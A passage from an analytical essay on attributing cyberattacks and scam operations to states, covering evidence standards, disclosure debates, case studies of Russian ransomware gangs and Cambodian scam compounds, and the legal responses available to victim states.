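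Local corruption makes a tip-off likely whatever the government wants. If bribed police leak half of all raids, the likelihood of a tip-off should be at least 0.5 in the first two columns. Raising both to 0.5 and leaving the third at 0.7 changes the final probabilities to 0.127 for honest weakness, 0.445 for indifference and 0.427 for encouragement. Indifference is now slightly more probable than encouragement, and honest weakness is more than three times as probable as before.

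Analysts also need a source for their priors. They could use Canfil's preliminary screening of states, for which he suggests drawing on intelligence, opinion polls and social research. This prevents analysts from choosing a prior to suit the accusation they already want to make, though it does not produce exact numbers. If other reasonable priors would change the conclusion, analysts should say so.

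### Proof in court and confidence in intelligence

International courts have no single rule for how much evidence is enough. Chen and colleagues describe four standards that scholars have observed, from the least demanding to the most:

- **Prima facie evidence** is only indicative, but supports a claim unless the other side rebuts it.
- **Preponderance of the evidence** means that one side's evidence outweighs the other's.
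- **Clear and convincing evidence** makes a claim highly and substantially more likely to be true than untrue.
- **Proof beyond reasonable doubt** leaves no room for rational doubt. The ICJ has required something close to this for exceptionally grave charges such as genocide, using the phrase "fully conclusive".

The burden of proof usually falls on the state that makes the claim. Some writers would reverse it for cyber attacks, because the state whose infrastructure the attackers used has better access to the facts. Chen and colleagues find that this reversal is not established law, though the European members of the group add that that state still has a duty of due diligence.

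A claimant can use documents, official statements, inquiries, expert testimony and digital forensics as evidence. Chen and colleagues stress that digital evidence is only as useful as the inferences it supports. The same is true of AI software that sorts large amounts of data. It may find connections that people miss, but the claimant must still be able to explain and check them. Courts can also rely on circumstantial evidence, as the ICJ did in *Corfu Channel*.

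The judges in that case also relied on evidence that Britain had gathered unlawfully in Albanian waters, although they condemned how it was obtained. Chen and colleagues disagree among themselves about using such evidence outside court. The Chinese members think states should not base public accusations on it, and they doubt that a response based on it would be lawful. The European members think the victim state is responsible for its unlawful search, but that this does not invalidate a correct attribution. The European view fits the *Corfu Channel* approach better, although it gives states with strong hacking services another reason to break into foreign networks.

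In the worked example, the final figure of 0.594 would barely meet a preponderance standard for the claim that the government encouraged the attack. The same evidence gives much better support to the weaker claim that the government at least ignored it, since the probabilities for "ignored" and "encouraged or more" add up to 0.965, or 0.873 after the adjustment for corruption. Judges do not calculate like this, but the comparison shows why a victim may have a good case that the host failed in its duty of due diligence even if its case that the host helped the attackers is poor. The victim would still have to prove the other elements of that duty, including knowledge and capacity.

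Intelligence analysts commonly rate how probable a claim is separately from how much confidence they have in the sources behind it. They may have high confidence that a minister probably approved an attack, or low confidence that he almost certainly did. No opposing lawyer tests these judgments, as one would in court. When officials tell the public that an attribution is "highly likely" or "almost certain", they are indicating how strong their evidence is, but these terms do not correspond to a legal standard.

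Most cyber accusations never reach a court, so governments have to decide for themselves how sure they need to be. The Chinese members of Chen's group believe that a state should meet a minimum standard before it takes countermeasures or acts in self-defence. The European members reply that international law sets no specific standard outside court, and that the accuser bears the legal risk of being wrong. Governments' published positions are vague. Germany speaks of a "sufficient level of confidence", Estonia wants reasonable rather than absolute certainty, and Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard.

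The usual compromise is a sliding scale for the evidence required, but lawyers describe the scale in two ways. Fan Yang, a legal scholar at Xiamen University and another contributor to the Carnegie collection, ties the required evidence mainly to the severity of the alleged offence. Chen and colleagues report a prevailing view that ties it to the severity of the planned response. The second version is better because a wrongly accused state suffers from the response. For example, the victim of a devastating attack needs little evidence to request a server's records but a great deal to bomb the building that houses the server.

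### Whether accusers should publish their evidence

Chen and colleagues found that none of the states with published positions on international law in cyberspace considers disclosing evidence a legal duty. Russia has said that states should not publicly blame others without technical evidence. The argument is therefore mostly about policy, and the United States and China have been the most prominent opponents in it.

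Fan Yang presents the Chinese case for disclosing evidence. An accusation without evidence is easy to make, so it deters little, and its target can dismiss it as slander. It may also anger the public at home and leave the accusing government with fewer options. Because only a few countries have strong intelligence services, the same states would always accuse the same others, who would grow more resentful. Fan Yang therefore wants governments to present clear and convincing evidence by default, in enough detail for others to check.

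Lu Chuanying, a co-editor of the collection, adds that the United States can obtain information from internet companies, domain-name organisations and financial agencies on its own territory. An accused state without that access may reach a different conclusion in good faith. Lu also complains of overstatement, citing a case in which American prosecutors claimed that China had stolen data on COVID-19 vaccines. Lu says their evidence showed only that Chinese hackers had probed vaccine makers' networks for weaknesses.

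The American case for secrecy rests on the harm that publishing evidence could do. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, explains that disclosure can expose intelligence sources, which may leave agencies unable to watch or disrupt the hackers. The hackers may also learn from their mistakes. Some purposes of public attribution don't require courtroom proof. Naming a likely attacker can prompt companies to repair their systems and show other governments what Washington considers unacceptable.

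Bateman found no public attribution by the US government that anyone later proved wrong. This record is reassuring, though secrecy makes such mistakes harder for outsiders to prove. Bateman thinks that leaks and contradictory reports from private companies help keep officials honest. He notes, as an exception, that officials in Donald Trump's first term publicly denied that Russia was supporting the president's re-election, although intelligence analysts had concluded that it was.

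Americans can reply that Beijing monitors its networks well enough to know whether an accusation is true. That may be a sufficient answer to the Chinese government, but it does not help a third country that Washington asks to join in sanctions. The reply also assumes that Chinese leaders know what their officers and contractors are doing, which is in dispute when a rogue unit is a serious possibility. After the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, some American security researchers doubted the accusation because officials had released so little information.

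Joint accusations do not fully solve this problem. Several governments blamed Russia for the NotPetya malware in 2018, within about a week of one another. Xu Manshu of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies accepts that a coalition may make an accusation more credible, but argues that the underlying attribution remains uncertain. Whether she is right depends on where the allies got their evidence. Six governments that investigated separately provide much stronger support than six that read the same American briefing, just as one corrupt official should not count twice in the worked example.

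Governments have options between staying silent and publishing all their evidence. Fan Yang proposes a confidential consultation with the accused state, within a time limit, before any public accusation. The collection's conclusion suggests that Washington could announce that an attack was state-sponsored and that it knows which state was responsible, without naming it. Lu proposes a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Such a body could test evidence impartially, but it would depend on governments to share intelligence that they now keep from each other.

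How much evidence a government can publish also depends on the rung it alleges. To show that a host state ignored an attack, a victim can release its own warnings, their dates and the replies it received, without exposing a spy. An accusation that the host ordered the attack may rest on an intercepted message, and publishing it could end the interception. Evidence for more serious accusations therefore tends to be harder to publish. A victim that wants other countries to support coercive measures will often do better to accuse the host only of what it can show publicly, even if its analysts suspect something worse.

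### Common errors in grading

The most common mistake is to treat a shared interest as proof of control. Chatham House warns that open sources often show only that a group's actions suit a state, not that the state assigned them. Xu's essay illustrates this risk. In March 2021 the White House promised a partly "unseen" response to Russian hacking, and in May a criminal ransomware attack led an American company to shut down the country's largest fuel pipeline. Xu suggests that, if American forces had attacked Russian systems in the meantime, the ransomware attack could logically be Russian retaliation. But a gang looking for a rich victim would explain the sequence just as well, and Xu also quotes President Biden as saying there was so far no evidence of Russian state involvement.

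Conduct that leaves the attackers worse off would be better evidence of control. A gang that gives up a large ransom to destroy a ministry's files is acting against its financial interest, so analysts have reason to ask whether someone persuaded it, though it may have acted out of political conviction.

When parts of a state act at odds with one another, analysts should grade each body separately. Suppose a justice ministry sends investigators to help the victim, a local police chief warns the gang, and an intelligence officer gives it targets. An average of "about rung 3" would describe none of them. Analysts should then establish what the national leadership knew, whether it could overrule these bodies, and what it did once it found out. A government deserves some time to discipline a disloyal officer, but its excuse becomes less credible each time it blames a different rogue officer for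 an attack.

Grades also go out of date as groups change. Chatham House describes groups that rebrand, split and merge, sometimes to hide and sometimes because members have quarrelled. An old finding about a group may therefore concern people who have left it, while a group with a new name may have the same members and patron.

A grade should include the dates of the operation and of the evidence, because state policy can change. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. According to Bateman, American officials and security companies reported that Chinese espionage against American targets declined after the agreement but later returned to its earlier level. An analyst relying on evidence from before either change would have missed it. A grade should also include the developments that would lead analysts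 to revise it, such as the conviction of an organiser or a new payment from an intelligence officer.

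## Two test cases: ransomware in Russia and scam compounds in Cambodia

Russian ransomware gangs and Cambodian scam compounds operated for years with little police interference, and both governments have since announced many arrests. Outsiders know about the Russian gangs partly from criminals' leaked messages, and about the Cambodian compounds largely from people who got out of them.

### Russia's selective arrests

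Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) covers the period from May 2024 to September 2025. It begins with Operation Endgame, a campaign in which Western police seized servers and money from businesses that ransomware gangs rely on, and published suspects' names. The company's analysts looked at which of these targets Russian authorities then pursued themselves. They drew on Russian court and press statements, criminal forums, Telegram channels and leaked chats.

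A strength of this design is that ignorance cannot easily explain why Moscow treated money launderers and ransomware leaders differently, because Western governments named both in the same campaign. But Recorded Future is a security vendor, and outsiders cannot check its private collection of forum material. The company says it treats the events as indicators rather than proof.

Its main finding is that since 2023 the Russian state has moved from "passive tolerance to active management" of cybercriminals. On this account, officials sacrifice criminals who are of little use and shield those who supply intelligence.

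The best evidence for this concerns Cryptex, one of three money-laundering services run by Sergei Ivanov. American and European authorities seized the services' infrastructure in September 2024. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced a criminal case, nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of roubles worth $16 million. Ivanov was still in pre-trial detention that December. Recorded Future argues that a week is too short to prepare such an operation across several regions, so the Russian authorities had probably been watching Ivanov for some time. That is a fair inference about what they knew, but it is weaker evidence that anyone had held the case back, because detectives also wait while they build a large case.

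Russian police treated the leaders of Conti differently. Conti was a ransomware gang closely tied to the makers of Trickbot, a program for breaking into computers. In May 2025, German police announced that four more members of the Trickbot group were on the EU's most-wanted list, including Vitalii Kovalev, whom they identify as Conti's leader. Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against the four when it published its study that October.

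Bribery could produce the same pattern. Recorded Future thinks criminals most likely pay the security services for protection, and accepts that agencies may be rivals. Cryptex might then have fallen because its protectors lost a dispute or because it had paid the wrong people. The American government says Ivanov's services laundered more than a billion dollars. He could presumably have afforded protection, which slightly favours the view that usefulness matters more than money.

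The theory of managed impunity is also hard to refute. The company interprets brief detentions of Conti members as a way to satisfy foreign critics, and Ivanov's much longer detention as "prosecutorial theater". If both short and long detentions count as support for the theory, neither tests it well. A long prison sentence for Kovalev would be better evidence against it.

Even a genuine arrest may have little to do with foreign victims. In April 2025, Russian police arrested two executives of Aeza, a hosting company, for allegedly hosting a drug market that served Russian customers. Aeza had also hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign aimed at Europe. The arrests show that the police could act against a hosting company, but not that Moscow wanted to help foreigners attacked by Aeza's other customers.

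### Conti, REvil and Evil Corp

In February 2022, Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and someone then leaked a large archive of the gang's internal messages. The messages are unusually valuable because members did not write them for outsiders. In them, a senior member who called himself "Professor" mentions contacts in the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, who wanted information about COVID-19. He also supplied a list for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, to review. Conti supposedly targeted people linked to Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, on behalf of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

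One of Recorded Future's key findings is that leaked communications expose "direct, tasking-level coordination", but its detailed discussion is more cautious. It calls the evidence for tasking "anecdotal" and says the officials involved are unknown. It cannot tell whether Professor was an informant or was paying bribes to avoid arrest. It also cannot tell whether anyone ordered Conti's 2020 breach of Academi, an American military contractor, although Russian officials apparently received the files. The cautious version is more convincing, because a criminal may exaggerate his connections to impress colleagues, and an officer may accept stolen files without having asked for them.

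The messages contain much less evidence of the state's role in Conti's main business, extorting foreign companies. An order to spy on Bellingcat would put that operation on rung 7, but it would not make the extortion a state project. The extortion fits rung 3, since the security services knew Kovalev and no serious prosecution followed.

The Russian government changed its position on REvil, another ransomware gang. In January 2022, the FSB detained alleged members and said it was responding to an American request. Recorded Future, which dates the arrests to 2023, says that courts gave the men suspended sentences. But according to Russian press reports, four members received prison terms of four and a half to six years in October 2024, and four others went free in June 2025 because they had already served enough time in detention.

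The REvil defendants spent more than three years in custody, which is a substantial punishment and more than a staged arrest requires. But the charges mainly concerned stolen payment cards, so the trials did little to establish responsibility for the attacks on foreign companies. Cooperation with Washington largely collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russian prosecutors may have lacked American evidence. The arrests moved Russia towards rung 1 in its treatment of REvil, but the later trials do not show whether the government was unable to prove the larger crimes or did not want to.

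The strongest official claims of state direction concern Evil Corp, a gang that began by stealing from bank accounts and later turned to ransomware. When the US Treasury sanctioned the gang in December 2019, it said that the gang's leader, Maksim Yakubets, had been working for the FSB as of 2017. In October 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency said that Russian intelligence services had tasked Evil Corp before 2019 with cyber attacks and espionage against NATO countries. The agency also said that Yakubets's father-in-law, a former senior FSB official, had used his influence to protect the gang after the American sanctions.

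These statements are stronger evidence than a boast in a chat room, but the two governments may have used the same sources, and neither published enough for outsiders to reconstruct its reasoning. The claims also concern different kinds of state involvement. Spying on a state's instructions belongs on rung 7. Protection arranged by a retired official could be a private favour, unless serving officers knowingly provided it.

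The table grades each operation separately.

| Group and operation | Main evidence | Rung it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptex, before September 2024 | The speed of the later arrests suggests earlier surveillance | 3, with moderate confidence |
| Cryptex, from October 2024 | Mass arrests, seizures, detention of the owner | 1 |
| REvil, before January 2022 | The authorities probably knew of the gang and acted under foreign pressure | 3 |
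| REvil, from January 2022 | Arrests and years in custody, mostly on lesser charges | 1 or 2 |
| Conti, extortion for profit | No known action against leaders whom Germany named | 3 |
| Conti, spying on Bellingcat | Leaked messages between criminals | 7, with low confidence |
| Evil Corp, espionage before 2019 | American and British official statements | 7 |
| Evil Corp, theft and ransomware | Alleged protection through a former FSB official | 3, or 5 if serving officers helped |

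In March 2026, Chatham House described a less orderly system than the state-managed market the vendor describes. In its account, there are many actors, and their roles change with the operation, the target or the political situation. State hackers sometimes subcontract parts of a campaign to criminals. Chatham House thinks the disorder helps Russia by making culprits harder to identify, though that does not show that Russia planned it.

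This second reading supports grading by operation and gives less support to the idea of a central policy. It is not fully independent, because Chatham House draws on how Recorded Future and other companies classify groups. Chatham House also warns that analysts who rely on public sources see only a fraction of what happens, so some operations on rung 3 may belong higher.

### Cambodia before the crackdown

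Scam compounds are guarded sites where criminal gangs run online fraud, often with workers they have lured with false job offers and do not let leave. The compounds harm the people inside as well as the foreigners who lose money. Amnesty International has mainly studied the harm to the workers, so its findings are better evidence of whether Cambodia protected people on its soil than of whether it met its duties to the countries where the fraud victims live. But a government that knows about forced labour in a compound usually has good reason to suspect that the workers are being made to commit fraud.

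Amnesty International's *I Was Someone Else's Property* (2025) identified at least 53 scam compounds in Cambodia. Its researchers interviewed 58 survivors, nine of them children, between September 2023 and May 2025, and reviewed records of 365 other victims. They visited all but one of the compounds and used photographs, satellite images and survivors' descriptions to check where people had been held.

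They then looked at what the police or army had done at each site:

| What the authorities did | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Intervened at least once, but abuses continued | 20 |
| Apparently never investigated | 18 |
| Intervened or investigated to some extent, with an unclear outcome | 13 |
| Intervened, and the compound appeared to shut | 2 |

At nine of the 20 compounds where abuses continued, the authorities had intervened more than once. In many "rescues", the police met a manager or guard at the gate, collected the person who had asked for help, and did not enter the compound. This is stronger evidence of unwillingness than a failure to find the compound would be, because the officers knew where the crime was happening and who to question first.

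The government's reply partly confirms this account. In May 2025, its anti-trafficking committee told Amnesty International that foreigners had sent 3,553 requests for intervention in 2024 and early 2025. The authorities had found the people in 1,762 cases and failed to find them in 335. They classed the other 1,456 as irregular because the requests lacked identification, an address or contact details. The committee also reported crackdowns at 28 locations, 19 court cases and the arrest of 92 ringleaders and accomplices.

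Those figures show some effort, and a message without an address is hard to act on. But the committee said that officers often searched "with the cooperation of the premises' owner", and that the information police received did not count as a formal complaint requiring a criminal investigation. The committee did not respond to the list of 53 compounds. If police treat a report of captivity as a request to collect one person, they will leave the business running no matter how many people they collect.

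### The crackdown of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Prime Minister Hun Manet ordered a national campaign against online scams and warned officials that they could lose their posts if they did not take part. By mid-April 2026, the government claimed action in more than 250 scam cases, the closure of 91 casino locations and court proceedings involving about 1,089 suspects. It also said it had deported 13,039 foreigners involved in scams since January 2025.

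In January 2026, Cambodia arrested Chen Zhi, chairman of the Prince Group conglomerate, and sent him to China. American prosecutors had indicted him three months earlier for allegedly operating forced-labour compounds. In April, Cambodia's National Assembly passed a law specifically against technology-based scams.

Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) tests these claims against evidence up to the end of April. Amnesty interviewed 73 more survivors from 20 compounds and identified 33 further sites, bringing the total to 86. It found evidence that the authorities had intervened at 24 of the 86 during the campaign. Abuses continued afterwards in at least three of those.

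The 24 interventions do not disprove the government's figure of more than 250. The government counts scam cases, which may include rented flats and small offices, while Amnesty International counts sites where it has confirmed abuses. Amnesty also accepts that the police probably visited places it did not learn about. A published list of addresses could settle much of the disagreement, but the government published few locations and did not answer a request for details.

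The totals can conceal incomplete raids. On 22 July 2025, police brought a photographer to a compound in Mondulkiri, an eastern province, and arrested 149 foreigners and several Cambodian guards. Press photographs appeared to show police in only two sections of the site. Two captives later told Amnesty International that they had been in a third section, which the police never visited. They recognised guards and other people in the photographs. Researchers who visited afterwards saw many people still inside.

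Eight other survivors said that guards or managers told them to leave because the police were coming. Two of them were driven across the country to another compound, and one said that cars with military licence plates escorted them. Amnesty International infers that managers and local authorities probably colluded.

The inference of official help is stronger in some cases than in others. Managers could have expected raids based on the government's announcements. At one compound, they told people to leave in January 2026, but the police did not arrive until 10 February. Elsewhere, managers moved captives to avoid a raid and the police arrived at the new location soon afterwards, which suggests that the managers had poor information. The military plates are harder to explain without official help, but someone with access to a military vehicle or false plates could have used them without an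 order from the capital.

Eight survivors of a large compound near the Vietnamese border said police came regularly to drink coffee or remove bodies. One woman said an officer ignored her when she asked him for help in English after a death. If these accounts are true, those officers cannot claim they did not know what was happening there. Amnesty International found no sign that police intervened at the compound during the campaign.

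### Inadequate, ignored or encouraged?

Some evidence supports placing Cambodia on rung 2. Provincial police at one mountain compound admitted in February 2026 that they were overwhelmed and might not have had enough officers. The scam industry is rich, its managers move quickly, and the authorities have faced a sudden exodus of foreigners without papers. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reportedly praised the government's "clear political will". The information minister, Neth Pheaktra, rejected claims that Cambodia tolerates abuse linked to the compounds and said the authorities screened everyone to separate victims from perpetrators.

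That reply is hard to reconcile with the accounts of the 73 survivors, none of whom said that the authorities had recognised them as trafficking victims. A shortage of police also does not explain the government's treatment of people who exposed the industry. Since 2022, the authorities have arrested at least six journalists and rescue workers and closed a news outlet that reported regularly on the compounds. These steps took up police time and left investigators with less information.

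The casino licences are further evidence that incapacity is not the only explanation. The July order required the national gambling commission to keep scams, torture and trafficking out of licensed casinos. In December 2025 and January 2026, the commission approved plans for at least 16 new casinos that Amnesty International links directly to known compounds. It could have refused those plans without anyone having to raid a compound. Officials may have carelessly failed to compare the plans with the list of compounds, and the head of the government's anti-scam secretariat later promised to use Amnesty's findings in further investigations. The commission's response to those findings would show whether carelessness is a credible explanation.

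Rung 3 best fits the national government for the years before July 2025. When Amnesty International published its first report, it said that the government could stop the abuses but had "chosen not to". The repeated visits and handovers at the gate support that judgement for the 20 sites where abuses continued. The support is less clear for the 18 sites that the authorities apparently never investigated, because outsiders would first need to show what officials knew.

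Rung 4 fits Cambodia poorly because its leaders publicly condemn the scam industry. Hun Manet said in February 2026 that it was "destroying our honest economy". Officials who tip off compound managers or escort captives give practical help, which fits rung 5 if it reflects policy. The evidence shows that some officials have given such help but does not establish that the national leadership chose this as policy.

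By April 2026, Cambodia's government was no longer simply ignoring the industry, but its national campaign was enforced too unevenly across sites to give the country a single grade. A compound that police emptied and kept shut fits rung 1, while one that police visited for coffee still fits rung 3 or higher. These grades apply only up to April 2026 because the government has extended the campaign.

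### When officials profit privately

American assessments put more emphasis on senior officials. The US State Department's *2024 Trafficking in Persons Report* called official complicity "widespread and endemic", though it credited Cambodia with some steps, such as opening a support centre for victims. The *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* went further, finding a "government pattern" of trafficking in online scam operations, though no explicit government policy of it. It said senior officials had intimidated victims and witnesses, impeded investigations and steered prosecutions away from forced labour.

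Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Impact of Our Report Policies and Patterns* traces the distinction between policy and pattern to a 2019 amendment to American law requiring Washington to identify governments with either. The consultancy had published a report arguing that Cambodia met the test and listing several forms of state support, including protection by people linked to the state, impunity for the elite, official inaction and financial incentives.

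Healey's scale has no rung for a pattern of official conduct without a policy behind it. Rungs 3 and 4 describe what a government does "as a matter of policy", which assumes that someone made a decision on the state's behalf. Corruption can produce the same result without such a decision. If twenty officials each take money to protect a different compound, the industry is protected nationally even though no cabinet approved it.

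The American report also alleges that senior officials profited by letting scam operators use properties the officials own, according to Cambodia Investment Review's *US Trafficking Report Highlights Risks That Could Affect Cambodia’s Investment Climate*. A minister who leases out a building is acting privately, but if he then tells the police to stay away from it, he is using the power of his office. The scale should distinguish the two acts, as the law of attribution does, because the rent is evidence of the official's interest, while the instruction to the police is evidence of state support.

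Officials' private interests are harder to separate from state policy when the officials are senior. If the people who profit also decide whom the police investigate, their interests can become unwritten policy. The Cambodia Daily's *US warns Cambodia of systemic complicity in human trafficking* reports that the United States criticised Cambodia for failing to prosecute a senator from the ruling party. If prosecutors had enough evidence to charge him, that failure suggests higher-level protection more strongly than a local tip-off does.

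Hun Manet's order made cooperation part of officials' performance reviews and threatened dismissal. If the government removed and prosecuted officials who protected compounds, corruption below the leadership would be the better explanation. Amnesty International found no public information on disciplinary action against officials or investigations into police collusion. Secrecy may explain part of that gap, but a government that publicises exact deportation figures has an obvious reason to publicise the dismissal of corrupt police chiefs too.

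### Why capacity is easier to prove than control

Selective enforcement is strong evidence of capacity because each police action shows what the police can do. After nearly 100 arrests in the Cryptex case, Russia could not plausibly claim that it had no means of investigating cybercriminals. The Mondulkiri raid is even stronger evidence because the police were already inside the compound and would have needed little more capacity to search its third section. They may have overlooked that section on the day, but this excuse becomes less plausible the longer they go without returning.

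Comparing how a state treats two targets is weaker evidence when one is harder to act against than the other. Arresting a money launderer who lives openly in Russia is easier than finding a hacker known only by a nickname, and emptying a building is easier than convicting its owner. Even so, Russia's failure to act against Kovalev is hard to excuse, because German police had published his name.

Evidence of state control is much scarcer. The most specific claims about Russian orders concern espionage by Conti and Evil Corp, not the ransomware attacks that made them rich. In Cambodia, survivors described officials who warned or escorted managers, but Amnesty International does not report any official choosing whom the scammers should defraud. The criminals in both countries already had a financial reason to target foreigners, so they did not need such orders.

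Ransomware gangs' rules about targets do not prove that the Russian state controls them. Recorded Future found that ransomware operators forbid attacks on former Soviet states and on the BRICS countries, a group that includes Russia, China and India. An official might have given them that list, but a gang could also have written it on its own to avoid prison in Russia.

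## What each rung permits in response

When a government blames Russia for sheltering a ransomware gang, or Cambodia for leaving a scam compound alone, what it may lawfully do in response depends on the rung, how serious the harm was, whether it is continuing and which obligation the host state broke. Theft of trade secrets by a state's own hackers is on rung 9 but does not justify military force, while a massacre by a group that its host merely ignored is on rung 3 but can start a serious legal argument about whether force is allowed.

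*Strategies for Resolving the Cyber Attribution Challenge* (Yannakogeorgos, 2013), a paper for the US Air Force's research institute, matches responses to Healey's rungs. It proposes development aid for governments that prohibit attacks, diplomacy and sanctions for those that ignore, encourage, shape or coordinate them, and defence against those on higher rungs. A government that refused aid would move up to the next group. The defensive options range from slowing internet traffic to bombing. The order is sensible as policy, but it leaves out most of the legal conditions, which differ for each response.

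### Aid, retorsion and sanctions

Aid and joint policing require only the host government's consent. Without it, even a well-meant police operation can be unlawful. Schmitt and Watts say that a state violates another's sovereignty if its police carry out cyber operations against private companies there without permission.

Prosecutors can do more on their own. *Cybercrime vs. Cyberwar*, by Eoyang and Keitner, describes the American practice of "attribution by indictment", in which the Justice Department publicly charges foreign hackers, including some who work for governments. The paper argues that describing cybercrime in the language of war has left American police without enough training or money to pursue it, but accepts that weak international cooperation has been a major obstacle to catching and punishing offenders. An indictment is therefore most useful on rungs 1 and 2, where the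 local police will act on it. On rung 3, it mainly makes foreign travel risky for the suspect.

Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, requires no wrong by the target. The International Law Commission (2001) gives the examples of limiting diplomatic contact, imposing embargoes and withdrawing voluntary aid. A state may do these things for any reason, provided it breaks no obligation to the target. Retorsion is therefore lawful against governments on every rung, including one on rung 1 that has done everything the victim asked.

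The word "sanctions", which the International Law Commission calls imprecise, covers measures with different legal bases. A travel ban on a gang leader is normally retorsion. A trade embargo is retorsion only if no treaty protects the trade, and many governments have promised each other market access as members of the World Trade Organization. Freezing another state's own assets may breach several obligations, so the sanctioning state would need to justify it as a countermeasure.

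The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member state. To do so, it must find a threat to peace, but it need not find that the target broke the law. Any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, and CSIS notes that governments are reluctant to agree to coercive measures over cyber incidents.

### Countermeasures

Countermeasures go further than retorsion because they would otherwise breach an obligation to the target state. Suppose a treaty gives the host state's airline the right to land in the victim's capital. The victim would normally breach the treaty by suspending that right, but may do so if the host has wronged it and the response meets several further conditions.

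Countermeasures are lawful only if the host has actually broken an obligation, and an honest mistake is no defence. If the host turns out to be innocent, the state that suspended the flights has broken the treaty. The victim must also demand that the host meet its obligations and offer to negotiate. The Commission's articles allow urgent measures before negotiations if the victim needs them to preserve its rights, which matters when attackers can move their servers overnight.

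The victim may take countermeasures only to make the host stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. It should therefore choose measures that are as reversible as possible and lift them once the host complies. It may aim them only at the responsible state. If the victim breaks into a server in a third country to reach the gang, the host's wrongdoing does not excuse the breach of the third country's rights.

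Proportionality means that the response must be commensurate with the injury, given the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake, but it need not take the same form as the wrong. In the *Air Services* arbitration of 1978, France had refused to let an American airline switch to a different aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and the arbitrators accepted this as proportionate. The ICJ found Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube disproportionate. Hungary had broken a treaty by abandoning a joint dam project, but the diversion deprived it of most of its share of the river.

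Acts that are never lawful as countermeasures include the use of force, violations of fundamental human rights and violations of diplomats' inviolability. The International Law Commission explains that diplomats would otherwise become "resident hostages" for their governments' behaviour. States may still expel them, because diplomatic law expressly permits it.

Lawyers disagree about whether other states may take countermeasures in support of the victim. The International Law Commission called the practice controversial and "embryonic", and left the question open. *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* says that only the victim may act, while Estonia has argued since 2019 that other states may also take countermeasures. Estonia's view would most benefit a small country that has few treaties to suspend.

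Private companies may not take countermeasures on their own, but Schmitt and Watts think a state may authorise a company to carry one out on its behalf. The state would then be responsible for the company's mistakes.

### Answering the host's failure or the attack itself

A state may take countermeasures only in response to another state's wrongful act, so it cannot take them against a gang as such. If the law attributes the gang's attack to the host state, the attack is the host's wrongful act and the victim state may respond to it. Otherwise, the victim may respond only to the host's failure to exercise due diligence.

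Suppose a gang encrypts a hospital's records on Monday. On Tuesday, the victim state sends the host government the address of the gang's server, but the host's police do nothing. On Friday, the gang uses the same server to disable an ambulance service.

If the host ordered both attacks, the victim can take countermeasures until the host ends the attacks and compensates the hospital and the ambulance service. If the host merely ignored the warning, it was in the wrong only later in the week, after a reasonable time to respond had passed, because on Monday it knew nothing about the gang. The victim may then press the host to act against the server, perhaps by suspending a cooperation treaty or the airline's landing rights.

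Schmitt and Watts say that the victim may also hack the server as a countermeasure, since the host's failure excuses what would otherwise violate its sovereignty. But the response must be proportionate to the host's due diligence obligation, not to the size of the gang's operation. Briefly disabling the server would probably be proportionate. Shutting down the host's hospitals would be unlawful on several grounds, and freezing its central bank's reserves to recover Monday's losses would be hard to defend.

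The difference shrinks the longer the host does nothing. The International Law Commission's formula starts from the injury, and a government that could have stopped an attack with one police visit has arguably contributed to all of the damage. A victim state that keeps a dated record of its warnings can therefore justify a stronger response over time without proving that the host controlled the attackers.

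Unlike attribution, this route depends on due diligence being a binding duty in cyberspace, which some governments doubt. If they are right, the host's inaction is not a wrong in itself, and any countermeasure taken in response to it is unlawful.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity can excuse a breach even when the host state has done nothing wrong. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) limit this excuse to acts that are the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. Manton's *Necessity in International Law* (2016) describes necessity as breaching an obligation owed to a less imperilled state.

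The usual example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and began leaking oil. After other efforts failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Liberia had not wronged Britain, but the oil threatened a long stretch of coast.

Schmitt and Watts apply the same reasoning to cyber attacks. If hackers are about to bring down a country's power grid, the victim may disable the servers they are using, regardless of who the hackers work for or how helpful the host has been. Necessity therefore gives the victim its only strong response against a host on rung 1 or 2. The plea fails if the host could disconnect the servers in time, because the victim would then have another way to stop the attack. It also fails if the victim contributed to the emergency, which a government that ignored years of warnings about its grid may have done.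 Necessity does not excuse a breach of the ban on force.

### Force in self-defence

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Self-defence requires an "armed attack". In the case about the contras, the ICJ reserved that term for the gravest uses of force and held that arming rebels, though unlawful, did not qualify. A government on rung 5 that arms a violent group may therefore be open to countermeasures but not to a lawful military response.

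The United States takes the minority view that any unlawful use of force permits self-defence. This matters for uses of force that the majority view considers too minor to be armed attacks. Schmitt and Watts report that the experts behind the first *Tallinn Manual* agreed that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was a use of force, but that only some thought it grave enough to be an armed attack. Finlay and Payne wrote in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* (2019) that few if any known cyber attacks had amounted even to a use of force.

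Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, and delay weakens the claim of necessity. Finlay and Payne give the example of WannaCry, ransomware that hit more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries within a day in May 2017. The United States did not publicly blame North Korea until December. Even if WannaCry had been an armed attack, a military response seven months later would have looked more like retaliation than defence. Because careful attribution takes time, a state may lose the right to use force in self-defence before it has enough evidence to identify the attacker.

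### Afghanistan and the host that is unable or unwilling

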